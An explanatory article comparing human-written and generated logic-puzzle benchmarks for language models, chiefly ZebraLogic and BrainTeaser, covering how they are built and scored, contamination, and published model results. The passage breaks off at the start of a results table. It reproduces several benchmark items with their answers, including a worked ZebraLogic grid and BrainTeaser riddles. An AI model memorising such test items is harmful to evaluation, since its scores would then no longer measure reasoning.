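# Logic-Puzzle and Brain-Teaser Benchmarks for Language Models: Human-Written and Generated Puzzle Sets Compared

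## What is a puzzle benchmark, and how are puzzles written or generated for one?

A puzzle benchmark is a collection of puzzles that researchers give to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to measure how well they reason. Each puzzle is called an item. The answer key contains the reference answers, and accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key. In a written puzzle set, people composed the puzzles, usually for other people to solve. In a generated (or synthetic) puzzle set, a program produced the puzzles and usually computed the answers too. Researchers draw conclusions about reasoning from both kinds, but a riddle from a website and a program's grid of clues make quite different demands on a solver, and the riddle may have been online for years before the model was trained.

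Puzzles attracted language researchers well before chatbots. Mitra and Baral (2015), in *Learning to Automatically Solve Logic Grid Puzzles*, valued them because they are short, use everyday language with varied background stories, and require a solver to understand every clue precisely. The text never states the solution, so a program cannot simply find it there. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, test current models on puzzles for similar reasons, because each one is short and self-contained and has an answer that a person has verified.

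Researchers differ on whether puzzles should test knowledge as well as reasoning. Sharma and colleagues value puzzles because they require world knowledge and leaps of thought as well as multi-step reasoning. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, want a test that separates reasoning from knowledge, gives the researcher exact control over difficulty, keeps its puzzles out of training data and allows automatic marking. The first approach leads fairly naturally to human-written puzzles, and the second to program-generated ones.

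### Three kinds of puzzle

In a deduction puzzle, the solver combines clues until only one answer is left. For example, if the Norwegian lives in the first house and also lives next to the blue house, then the second house is blue. Those two clues come from the most famous logic grid puzzle, a type of puzzle where the solver works out which attributes belong to which person or house. Each category (nationalities, colors, pets) has the same number of members, the solver uses each member once, and exactly one arrangement fits all the clues.

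A solver answers a lateral-thinking puzzle by dropping an assumption that the wording invites. An example is "How can a man shave all day and still have a beard?" The man is a barber who shaves other people. A solver who assumes that he shaves himself won't reach this answer, however carefully they reason.

The answer to a word puzzle depends on the letters or double meanings of its words. For example, the answer to "Which cheese is made backwards?" is Edam, because "Edam" is "made" spelled backwards.

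The boundaries between these kinds are loose. *BRAINTEASER* (Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) classes the Edam question as lateral thinking too, because the solver has to give up the normal meaning of "made". It classes ordinary riddles as vertical, or step-by-step, thinking, including "What has five fingers but is not alive?" (a glove), from *RiddleSense* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2021). *Puzzle Solving using Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Giadikiaroglou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, instead separates puzzles with explicit rules, such as Sudoku or chess problems, from puzzles without them, which puts the glove and the barber in the same class.

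Researchers also disagree on what counts as a puzzle. Giadikiaroglou and colleagues leave out mathematical puzzles and anything that needs a picture. But in Sharma and colleagues' Puzzling-Bench, recreational mathematics is one of the largest categories, and a third of the puzzles have an image in the question.

### Two routes to a puzzle set, and some in between

Most builders of written puzzle sets collect puzzles that people have already put on the web. For RiddleSense, Lin and colleagues took about 10,000 riddles with their answers from public riddle sites, corrected the spelling, merged duplicates and threw out riddles that were unreadable or had ambiguous answers, which left 5,715. They then made each riddle into a multiple-choice question with five options. To find wrong options, they used a program to search ConceptNet, a large public network of everyday concepts and their relations,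 for concepts linked to both the question and the answer. At least three paid online workers picked plausible wrong answers from that pool, and the team kept those that two or more had chosen. More experienced workers then wrote at least one further option by hand, because the pool was sometimes poor.

Human-written puzzles also contain mistakes. *Solving Logic Grid Puzzles with an Algorithm that Imitates Human Behavior* (2019) describes a solver for grid puzzles from a website. Eight defective puzzles had to be removed before the solver could be tested; for example, one clue referred to a label missing from its category. This left 69 puzzles.

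A generator works backwards from the solution. *The Bicameral Model* (2026), a paper on linking two language models that run in parallel, sets out the steps for one that makes logic grid puzzles:

1. The program makes up a solution. It picks categories and values at random and assigns the values to the people or objects in the puzzle.
2. It adds clues one at a time, drawing on 30 types of clue, until only one solution fits them all. Z3, a solver that searches for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, confirms this.
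3. It deletes clues that the puzzle can do without, going back to the first clue after every deletion, and stops when the loss of any single clue would let in a second solution.

Nobody has to write an answer key, because the program starts with the answer and then produces the clues. It can also generate a practically endless supply of puzzles, and the same paper tests its models on 1,000 new ones. For ZebraLogic, Lin and colleagues use a similar procedure that starts with a full list of true clues and removes some of them.

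Several benchmarks combine human writing with automatic generation. Jiang and colleagues collected lateral-thinking puzzles from websites, then had the language model GPT-4 draft a version of each in a new setting, and human annotators corrected the drafts. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) made templates from two famous grid puzzles that are widespread on the web. They reduced every clue to its logical form, so that "the dog's owner drinks coffee" became A = B. Then they replaced the letters with new words, in some variants for one category only and in others for all five. This gave them 19 variants of each puzzle with exactly the original logic, to which they added 4,250 puzzles from an ordinary generator. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), a study of near-copies of test items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reworded generated puzzles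 from ZebraLogic under instructions to keep the names, numbers and logic unchanged.

A second way to sort puzzle sets is by whether the logic or the text came first. *HyperLogic* (2026), which introduces a Chinese-language benchmark from Fudan University and Tencent, is built around this distinction. In logic-first construction ("reverse construction" in that paper), the builder fixes the formal structure and the answer, then turns them into sentences, as in ZebraLogic. In text-first construction ("forward construction"), someone writes the problem in ordinary language before anyone works out its formal structure and answer. The argument for writing the text first is that deciding how to model a situation is part of reasoning, and a text made from a formula largely spares the solver that decision.

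The distinction between text-first and logic-first puzzles is not the same as the one between written and generated puzzles. HyperLogic's problems begin as short situations written by students who have taken logic courses. AI agents then rewrite them to make them harder, so models produce much of the final wording, but the text still comes before the logic. A person composing a grid puzzle by hand may well start with the finished grid. The riddle about the glove has no formal structure at any stage.

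### How researchers mark the answers

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, and both RiddleSense and the benchmark of Jiang and colleagues use it. Jiang and colleagues also chose it because an open-ended lateral puzzle may have several good explanations, and an answer key can hardly list them all. But a model that picks at random from five options will still be right on about a fifth of the items.

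A model's score on a grid puzzle depends on whether it gets credit for each correct cell or only for a fully correct grid. Five houses with five attributes each allow (5!)<sup>5</sup>, or about 25 billion, ways to fill in the grid, so a random filling is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but it will still get about one cell in five right. Beyer and Reed give credit by cell. Lin and colleagues, in ZebraLogic, also report accuracy by cell, but mainly count a puzzle as solved only when every cell is right. Accuracies from two benchmarks are therefore seldom directly comparable, even when both use zebra puzzles.

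Free-form answers need more interpretation. For Puzzling-Bench, Sharma and colleagues first use a program to standardize the model's answer (turning "forty-two" into 42, for instance) and compare it with the answer key. If the program finds no match, a language model, called an LLM judge, decides whether the answer matches the key. The judge is convenient but can make mistakes, so a careful team checks its verdicts against those of other judges or people.

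Some papers report pass@k, the share of puzzles a model solves in at least one of k tries. This measure can be generous. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each independent try has about a 65% chance of solving the puzzle at least once in ten, and outside a test the user may have no way to tell which of the ten answers is right. A model can also use more computation within a single try. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of working before it answers; OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples.

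Even when the marking is perfect, contamination and saturation can make a score meaningless. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's puzzles or answers in a model's training data, which allows the model to recall an answer that it appears to work out. The training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, offers a partial check because puzzles first published after that date cannot have been in the data. Saturation occurs when leading models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them, even if it has no errors or leaks.

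### From the zebra puzzle to Puzzling-Bench

On 17 December 1962, the magazine *Life International* printed fifteen statements about five houses and asked readers who drinks water and who owns the zebra. Puzzles of this type have been called zebra puzzles ever since. They are also popularly called Einstein's riddle, after a legend that Einstein invented the puzzle as a boy. No evidence supports the legend, and the 1962 text names cigarette brands that did not exist when he was a boy.

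Computer scientists later used the zebra puzzle to test constraint-satisfaction algorithms, programs that look for values satisfying a list of conditions. Translating the English clues into those conditions was a separate problem. In 2015, Mitra and Baral presented a system that learned to translate clues into a logic programming language and then used an existing solver to find the answer. They described it as the first learning system to solve logic grid puzzles written in ordinary language without human help.

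RiddleSense followed in 2021, and BIG-bench shortly afterwards. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes BIG-bench as a benchmark of more than 200 language tasks, one of which consists of logic grid puzzles. According to *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023), this task has 200 puzzles, typically with two to five houses, and the model has to give the number of a house. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports searching for information on how the puzzles were sampled or generated and finding none, so it is hard to say whether this widely used task belongs with the written sets or the generated ones.

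BIG-bench also shows how quickly models can saturate a benchmark. Researchers selected 23 of its tasks for BIG-Bench Hard, excluding every task on which the best model already beat the average human rater. By 2025 the leading models scored close to the maximum on many of the 23, and a new suite, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, replaced them with harder counterparts. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) uses that suite alongside two newer collections of puzzle and logic tasks, Enigmata and SynLogic, in which programs check the answers against explicit rules.

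Jiang and colleagues published their lateral-thinking benchmark in 2023. They argued that earlier work had tested almost only vertical thinking, and that dataset builders often filtered out creative puzzles as noise. Giadikiaroglou and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2024 and found plenty of riddles and Sudoku-like puzzles, but little research on generating puzzles. They mention one generated collection, PuzzTe, which includes zebra puzzles and which nobody had yet tried on large language models.

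ZebraLogic, the best-known generated set, filled that gap in July 2024, first in a community article, Hugging Face's *ZebraLogic* (2024), and then in a full paper in 2025. Its first author, Bill Yuchen Lin, was also the first author of RiddleSense, an early written set. Others have since extended ZebraLogic. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) uses a companion set, ZebraExtreme, that contains only puzzles with larger solution spaces. Puzzling-Bench, a much larger written set, followed in November 2026 with 23,777 puzzles that hobbyists had posted on the website Puzzling Stack Exchange since 2014.

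Two benchmarks are called BrainTeaser, so a score reported under that name alone could belong to either. The first, by Jiang and colleagues (2023), has 1,119 multiple-choice items, counting rewritten variants, and all of them require lateral thinking. The second, used in *Creativity or Brute Force?* by Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), has 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles from the puzzle site Braingle. Its builders chose the puzzles for their difficulty, and models answer them in free form. Calling the first "BrainTeaser (2023)" and the second "the Braingle set" distinguishes them.

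## How does ZebraLogic generate logic grid puzzles, and what did it find?

ZebraLogic contains 1,000 logic grid puzzles, 40 for each of 25 grid sizes, from two houses with two attributes up to six houses with six. Lin and colleagues built it to raise the difficulty in known steps and see where models begin to fail. In early 2025, the best model they tested solved 81% of the puzzles but fewer than half of the largest ones, a decline they called the "curse of complexity". By 2026, leading models solved almost every puzzle in a sample from the set.

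### A puzzle as a constraint satisfaction problem

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a list of permitted values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together. A solution gives every variable one of its permitted values without breaking any constraint. In a school timetable, for example, each class is a variable, its permitted values are the available pairings of room and hour, and one constraint is that no teacher can take two classes at once.

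In a ZebraLogic puzzle with N houses and M attributes, every cell of the grid is a variable. Lin and colleagues write x<sub>a,k</sub> for the value of attribute a in house k, so x<sub>Drink,2</sub> is whatever the person in house 2 drinks. Each attribute has exactly N permitted values. The constraints are of two sorts:

- The uniqueness constraint requires the N houses to use each value of an attribute exactly once.
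- Each clue adds a constraint of its own. "Arnold is not in the first house" becomes x<sub>Name,1</sub> ≠ Arnold. "The person who likes milk is Eric" means that, for every house k, x<sub>Name,k</sub> = Eric if and only if x<sub>Drink,k</sub> = milk.

Some clues also imply facts that their formulas leave out. For example, the clue that the cook lives directly left of the milk drinker becomes the rule that if the cook is in house k, the milk drinker is in house k + 1. This rule doesn't cover the last house, so on its own it would allow the cook to live there, with no neighbor on the right. Lin and colleagues therefore add implicit constraints for the ends of the street.

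### How the generator works

ZebraLogic's generator builds each puzzle in five steps:

1. It picks M attributes from a list of 25, which includes nationality, phone model and hair color. Every puzzle includes the person's name.
2. It fills the grid at random, using each value once. This grid is the answer.
3. It lists all the clues of certain fixed types that are true of the grid.
4. It takes one clue off the list and has a solver check whether the remaining clues still allow only the original grid. If they do, the clue stays off. If they allow another grid as well, the clue goes back.
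5. It repeats step 4 until it can't remove any clue without letting in a second solution. Sentence templates then turn the remaining clues into English.

The clue types are simple relations between positions. In the table below, h(tea) is the number of the house where the tea drinker lives.

| Clue type | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Found at | The tea drinker lives in house 3 | h(tea) = 3 |
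| Not at | The musician does not drink tea | h(musician) ≠ h(tea) |
| Same house | The musician drinks tea | h(musician) = h(tea) |
| Directly left | The green house is just left of the white one | h(green) + 1 = h(white) |
| Side by side | The coffee and tea drinkers are neighbors | h(coffee) and h(tea) differ by 1 |
| Left of | The cook lives somewhere left of the gardener | h(cook) < h(gardener) |
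| One or two between | One house stands between the cook and the gardener | h(cook) and h(gardener) differ by 2 (or 3) |

The program removes clues at random, but it is more likely to pick simple types first, such as clues that give a position outright. The finished puzzles have 10.4 clues on average, with a median of nine.

The paper's pseudocode and prose differ on when clue removal stops, and the pseudocode almost certainly contains a misprint. In the pseudocode, a "break" command follows the first successful removal, so the program would delete one clue and finish. Deleting the command wouldn't fix the loop, which would then never end, because it stops only when the list of clues is empty and an empty list doesn't single out one grid. According to the prose, removal continues until no further clue can go, and Lin and colleagues also describe repeated removal in their July 2024 article.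 The paper's 3-by-3 example fits that description. A 3-by-3 grid has nine cells, so the program would list at least nine "found at" clues before adding other types, but the example has only six clues in total, which means more than one was removed.

The solver checks the logical form of the clues, not the English sentences, so the answer is guaranteed to be unique only if the reader interprets each sentence as intended. The list of attributes includes both "Animal" and "Pet", for example, and *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* warns that a value such as "cat" can be misread when two attributes share it. The system in that paper first relabels every value with its attribute.

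### A worked example

The paper's 3-by-3 example has three people (Eric, Peter and Arnold), three drinks (milk, water and tea) and three hobbies (photography, cooking and gardening). In slightly shortened form, its clues are:

1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

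The milk drinker is the best place to start. This person has a neighbor on the left (clue 4), which rules out house 1, and clue 6 rules out house 2. The milk drinker therefore lives in house 3 and is Eric (clue 2). The cook must then live in house 2 (clue 4).

Arnold can't live in house 1 (clue 1) or in house 3, which is Eric's, so he lives in house 2 and drinks water (clue 5). That leaves Peter and the tea for house 1. The photographer isn't in house 1 (clue 3), and the cook is in house 2, so the photographer is in house 3 and the gardener in house 1.

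| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

Without clue 6, the milk drinker could live in house 2 or house 3. House 3 leads to the same grid as before. If the milk drinker lives in house 2, then that person is Eric, Peter is the cook and drinks tea in house 1, and Arnold drinks water in house 3. Eric and Arnold could then be the photographer and the gardener in either order, which adds two solutions, for a total of three.

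The other five clues are also necessary. Dropping clue 4 leaves twelve solutions, and dropping any one of clues 1, 2, 3 and 5 leaves two. The fact that every clue is necessary matches the prose description of the generator, and a generator that stopped after one deletion would be very unlikely to produce such a puzzle.

### Search space and solver conflicts

Lin and colleagues measure a puzzle's difficulty in two ways. The first is the size of the search space, which is the number of candidate answers before the solver uses any clues. With N houses, the first value of an attribute can go in N places, the second in N − 1, and so on, so each attribute has N! arrangements. The M attributes vary independently, so the search space contains (N!)<sup>M</sup> candidate answers.

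For the 3-by-3 example this gives 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 candidates. A puzzle with four houses and five attributes has 24<sup>5</sup>, or about 8 million, and one with six houses and six attributes has 720<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Adding houses increases the number of candidates much more than adding attributes. Two houses with six attributes and six houses with two attributes both make a grid of 12 cells, but the first has 64 candidates and the second has 518,400.

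The size of the search space depends only on the dimensions of the grid, so it doesn't reflect how helpful the clues are. A 6-by-6 puzzle whose clues gave the position of every value would still have 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> candidates, although anyone could solve it by copying the clues into the grid.

The second measure, the number of solver conflicts, does depend on the clues. When the solver Z3 can deduce nothing more, it tries a value and follows the consequences. If they contradict a clue, this counts as a conflict, and Z3 records the cause and backtracks. In the worked example, trying the milk in house 1 would cause a conflict because there is no house to its left for the cook. Lin and colleagues run Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and take the average number of conflicts. They say that puzzles with no conflicts can typically be solved by reasoning forward from the clues, as in the solution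 above, while puzzles with many conflicts need extensive backtracking.

This count, too, depends on more than the puzzle, since it varies with how Z3 selects what to try. Lin and colleagues compare both measures with models' results, which leaves open whether the measures also predict what people find hard.

Results from another generator confirm that grids of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Bruun and Smart (2025), in *MultiZebraLogic*, add clues and then prune them, like the generator in *The Bicameral Model*. They use more clue types than ZebraLogic and mix in red herrings, which are clues with no useful information, such as the fact that snails are molluscs. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini solved 42% of their 4-by-5 puzzles with five red herrings each, compared with 88% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in the group of sizes that includes 4-by-5. Bruun and Smart measured that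 the red herrings lowered o3-mini's score by about 15 points, with an uncertainty of 7. That leaves about 30 points for other differences between the two sets, although Bruun and Smart attribute the whole gap to the red herrings.

### What NP-completeness implies

Lin and colleagues note that solving ZebraLogic's puzzles is an NP-complete problem. It is in NP because a computer can check a filled grid against the clues quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size. It is NP-complete because it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a quick general method for solving it would give a quick method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

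The proof uses Latin squares, which are square grids where each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column. Deciding whether a partly filled Latin square can be completed is a known NP-complete problem, and it can be written as a zebra puzzle. The columns become houses and the rows become attributes. The uniqueness constraint ensures that each symbol occurs once per row, "not at" clues keep a symbol from occurring twice in the same column, and "found at" clues give the entries already filled in. A quick method for solving all zebra puzzles would therefore also solve the Latin square problem.

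The result concerns the worst cases as grids grow without limit, so it doesn't show that any particular puzzle is hard or that puzzles of a fixed size, such as 6-by-6, are beyond a model. It also applies to deciding whether a solution exists, whereas every ZebraLogic puzzle is guaranteed to have exactly one. An ordinary program can solve every puzzle in the set, since the generator repeatedly used a solver to check the clues while making it.

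Lin and colleagues infer that the amount of reasoning a model needs may increase exponentially with puzzle size. That is a fair conclusion about the worst cases, but it applies equally to people and to Z3, and it is little help in predicting where a language model will start to fail.

### Results in early 2025

Each model received one solved example and then the puzzle, and was told to write out its reasoning and give the grid in a fixed format. Lin and colleagues divide the 25 sizes into four groups by search space, with 320 small, 280 medium, 200 large and 200 extra-large puzzles. The table gives the percentage of puzzles for which each model got every cell right.

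| Model | All | Small (under 10<sup>3</sup>) | Medium (10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup>) | Large (10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>) | Extra-large (10<sup>10</sup> or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 71.4 | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
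| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first three are reasoning models and score far higher than the rest. The others score mostly on the small puzzles, which contribute about 26 of Llama-3.1-405B's 32.6 points. The decline is steep even between neighboring groups. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy is 62.5% on 3-by-3 puzzles but 10% on 4-by-4 ones.

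o1's narrow lead over DeepSeek-R1 means little, because its score is the best of three runs, while DeepSeek-R1 had one. Lin and colleagues had every other model always choose its most probable next word to make the answers repeatable. They couldn't do this with o1, so they ran it three times. DeepSeek-R1 still did better on the small and medium puzzles and filled in a slightly larger share of individual cells correctly, 80.5% against 78.7%.

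A larger model helped only on small and medium puzzles. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was twice as accurate as the 8-billion-parameter version on small puzzles, and it solved 22.5% of medium ones, where the smaller model solved almost none. On large puzzles, it solved only three in 200. Most models did badly once the search space exceeded about 10 million candidates or Z3 encountered more than 20 conflicts.

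### More attempts or longer reasoning?

Since larger models didn't solve the harder puzzles, Lin and colleagues tried giving models more computation for each one. They had GPT-4o produce 128 answers to every puzzle and counted a puzzle as solved if any of them was correct (pass@128). This score is the upper limit for the 128 attempts, since it assumes an "oracle" that always picks out a correct answer when there is one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 69.1%, almost as high as o1-preview's.

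Luck explains part of this gain on the small puzzles. A program that guessed blindly, obeying only the uniqueness constraint, would solve about four in five of them within 128 tries, because most have fewer than 100 candidate solutions. Luck explains little of the gain on medium puzzles, where GPT-4o reached 92.9%. Even on the smallest medium grid, which has 1,296 candidates, 128 blind guesses would succeed less than one time in ten. On extra-large puzzles, GPT-4o reached only 7.0% with 128 attempts.

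Without an oracle, most of the gain disappeared. Lin and colleagues tried a majority vote, which chose the answer whose cell entries were most common across all the answers. It scored 38.0% with 32 answers and 37.6% with 128. Using a separate model trained to judge answer quality did worse, at 33.9%.

For these puzzles, though, a short program could pick out the right answer without knowing it in advance, because only one grid satisfies all the clues. GPT-4o was poor at checking its own answers. Asking it to find and correct its mistakes raised its accuracy from 31.7% to 33.0%, but a second request lowered it to 32.1%. Even when the researchers told it truthfully whether each answer was right or wrong, it reached only 34.8%.

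Longer reasoning worked much better. On ZebraLogic, o1-preview's reasoning, which users don't see, averaged about 5,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens of reasoning in its answers. For puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview used roughly 400 hidden tokens per conflict, but the total stopped rising beyond 30 conflicts. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may have reached the limit of its reasoning capacity there.

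That is only one possible reading, since a model could also stop because its training never rewarded longer work. The ratio also doesn't show that o1-preview backtracks as Z3 does. o1-preview used more tokens on the puzzles it got wrong, but those were generally harder, so it may simply write more when a puzzle is harder. The reasoning that o1 did show was often incomplete on larger grids. For example, it ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for a person, then chose house 3 without explaining why it couldn't be house 2. House 3 was correct, and the benchmark marks only the final grid.

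### Has the "curse of complexity" lasted?

Lin and colleagues claim that accuracy falls sharply as puzzles become more complex, and that this decline persists with larger models and more computation. They took this persistence as a sign of "inherent constraints" in the reasoning of current models, which the abstract of the July 2025 conference version changed to "fundamental constraints". Later results contradict the claim that the decline persists, within the range of ZebraLogic's own puzzles.

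Scores had already risen a good deal by then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the July 2024 article, solved 33.4% of the puzzles. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), published that May, a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 81.0% with long reasoning ("thinking" mode), equal to o1's result, and 35.2% without it. A version with 8 billion parameters scored 84.8% with thinking and 26.7% without. Doubling the parameters added about 4 points to the score with thinking, while thinking added 46 points to the smaller model's score and 58 to the larger one's. These results agree with Lin and colleagues' finding that size helps little, and they support the suggestion that developers should train models to reason step by step. They also make the talk of inherent limits look premature.

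Qwen, the Alibaba team behind these models, reports 95.0% for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 on its own model page, up from 37.7% for the previous version without thinking. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507*, dates the release to 21 July 2025, two days after the conference ended. The new model has no thinking mode, but Qwen recommends allowing it 16,384 tokens of output for most queries, which leaves plenty of room to work through a puzzle in the answer itself.

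The token limit greatly affects scores on ZebraLogic. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* limited models to 4,096 tokens, fewer than o1-preview had used on average. Under this limit, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for long reasoning solved 35.5% of the puzzles and none of the large or extra-large ones, while its counterpart without a thinking mode solved 70.9%. The paper suggests that long reasoning may have confused the first model, but it more likely ran out of tokens before it could answer.

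In September 2025, *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking*, a report from the Chinese company Meituan, gave scores from 90.9% to 97.5% for seven reasoning models. By 2026 the best models were almost level. *HyperLogic* tested three of them on 200 ZebraLogic puzzles, and they scored 98.5%, 99.5% and 100%. If the sample had the same mix of sizes as the full set, about 40 of the puzzles were extra-large, and even the weakest model, which made three mistakes overall, solved at least 37 of those. In early 2025, o1 had solved fewer than half of the extra-large puzzles.

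The official leaderboard doesn't reflect this rise. In June 2026 its top entry was still a version of o3-mini from January 2025, with 91.7%.

The first part of the claim has held up better, at least for smaller models. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on about 22% of large ZebraLogic puzzles but solved only one of 33 at 6-by-6. Other kinds of constraint puzzle also remained difficult. The seven models in Meituan's report scored between 0% and 70% on Sudoku puzzles, and the model with the highest ZebraLogic score got only 2%. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy collapses early on Sudoku and on graph coloring, where neighboring points in a network must have different colors. It attributes this to models failing to enforce all the rules at once, even when they can state them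 correctly.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help on bigger grids. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on 200 zebra puzzles from 5-by-5 to 8-by-8, most of them with distracting clues. When the models set their own reasoning length, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy, especially for DeepSeek-R1. The pattern was weaker when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Some of the longest attempts may therefore have run long because the model was already failing to solve the puzzle.

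ZebraExtreme, the companion set in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, extends the test to 400 puzzles with seven or eight houses and up to ten attributes. The largest have about 10<sup>46</sup> candidate solutions. Four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters, working without a solver, each solved between 0% and 1.25% of the set. These results don't show whether the leading models would also fail, because the tested models were small and had at most 30,720 tokens for each puzzle. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, used all its tokens on every puzzle without reaching an answer.

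## How does BrainTeaser test lateral thinking?

BrainTeaser (2023) is a multiple-choice test of whether a language model can drop a natural assumption when a puzzle requires it. Jiang and colleagues included three versions of every puzzle: the original, a rewording, and a new puzzle with the same trick. In 2023, people answered about 92% of the questions correctly, while ChatGPT managed 63% of the sentence puzzles and 53% of the word puzzles. The best entries in a 2024 competition answered nearly every question correctly, although the test set was small and entrants could train their models on similar puzzles first.

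### Finding the false premise

A cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for two days and rides out on Wednesday. How can that be? The answer is that Wednesday is the name of his horse. Jiang and colleagues use this puzzle to define lateral thinking in terms of premises, the statements that a solver takes to be true. The first three premises below are explicit, meaning that the puzzle states them, and the last two are implicit, meaning that the solver adds them from common sense.

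1. The cowboy rides into town on Friday.
2. He stays for two days.
3. He rides out on Wednesday.
4. Wednesday is a day of the week.
5. Sunday is two days after Friday.

These premises can't all be true. Premises 1, 2 and 5 imply that the cowboy leaves on a Sunday, but premises 3 and 4 imply that he leaves on a Wednesday. Lateral thinking means finding the implicit premise that must be dropped, which is premise 4, so that the other four are consistent. In a zebra puzzle, by contrast, every clue is true and the solver has to use them all.

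The paper's formal definition is slightly wrong because it requires an explanation that contradicts none of the premises. This is impossible while the premises contradict each other, and the correct answer contradicts premise 4. The definition works if the solver first removes the false premise.

The benchmark has sentence puzzles and word puzzles. In a sentence puzzle, the false premise is about the situation, as with the cowboy. Some sentence puzzles are closer to counting traps. In one, a doctor gives you three pills to take half an hour apart, and you have to work out how long they last. The answer is one hour, because you take the first pill right away. In a word puzzle, such as the one about Edam, the false premise is about what a word means. Sentence puzzles average about 35 tokens and word puzzles about 11, so word puzzles give the solver much less information.

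### From 10,000 web puzzles to 1,119 questions

Jiang and colleagues collected more than 10,000 puzzles with answers from public websites such as riddles.com. They removed near-duplicates, corrected typos and then checked the rest by hand, keeping only those that fit their definition. This left 373 puzzles, 209 of them sentence puzzles and 164 word puzzles.

Each puzzle then needed wrong options that were tempting but clearly wrong. For sentence puzzles, the researchers listed the premises and wrote options that changed one of the others while leaving the false premise in place. In the cowboy puzzle, one wrong option changes premise 2 (he spends his two days in town in bed) and another changes premise 5 (Friday and Saturday are holidays). The researchers used COMET, a model that generates everyday inferences, to produce candidates, which annotators revised. For word puzzles, the wrong options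 came from synonyms of the answer or things in the same category, such as other cheeses for Edam.

Jiang and colleagues say this method guarantees that the wrong options are wrong because the false premise still blocks the solution, but that doesn't quite follow. When several premises conflict, dropping any one of them may resolve the conflict. For example, the cowboy's dates might also work out if Sunday weren't two days after Friday. The holiday option fails only because a holiday doesn't change the calendar. The quality of the options therefore depends more on the annotators' judgment than on the method.

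The fourth option is always "None of the above", meant for solvers who can't get past their assumptions. It is the correct answer in 6% of the questions, where the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong option.

BrainTeaser also includes two variants of every puzzle, because models might have seen the originals on the web. A semantic reconstruction changes the wording but keeps the premises, the answer and the wrong options. A rephrasing tool produced these, and annotators corrected them. A context reconstruction applies the same trick to a new situation, so the answer changes too.

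| Version | Sentence puzzle | Word puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A cowboy arrives on Friday, stays two days and rides out on Wednesday (his horse is named Wednesday) | What part of London is in France? (the letter N) |
| Semantic reconstruction | The cowboy puzzle in other words (same answer) | Which area of London is inside France? (the letter N) |
| Context reconstruction | A pilot takes off on Tuesday, flies for 48 hours and lands on Tuesday (his airplane is named Tuesday) | What part of Korea is in China? (the letter A) |

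The benchmark has 1,119 questions, with three versions of each of the 373 puzzles. Three annotators checked a random sample of 102. On average, they judged 99% of the original questions and answers valid, and found that 100% of the semantic and 97% of the context reconstructions kept the original reasoning.

### Scoring puzzles in groups

Jiang and colleagues report accuracy on each version separately and by group. A group is a puzzle and its two variants, and a model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly. Group scoring is meant to distinguish models that understand the trick, which should recognize it in any setting, from models that have memorized the original, which should fail in a new setting.

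A group score can't be higher than the scores on single questions, so a lower one doesn't by itself show that a model is inconsistent. On sentence puzzles, ChatGPT answered between 59% and 68% of each version correctly. If its success on one version had been unrelated to its success on the others, it would have solved about 24% of the groups. If it had been as consistent as those scores allow, it would have solved 59%. It solved 40%, so when it solved one version, it was more likely to solve the others, but far from certain to.

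### Results from 2023 and early 2024

The table gives the percentage of questions each solver answered correctly without being given examples or further training. The GPT-4 scores cover the whole benchmark but come from a later paper, Jiang, Ilievski and Ma (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 9*. Flan-T5 and RoBERTa-L are older, smaller models.

| Puzzles | Solver | Original | Semantic | Context | All three |
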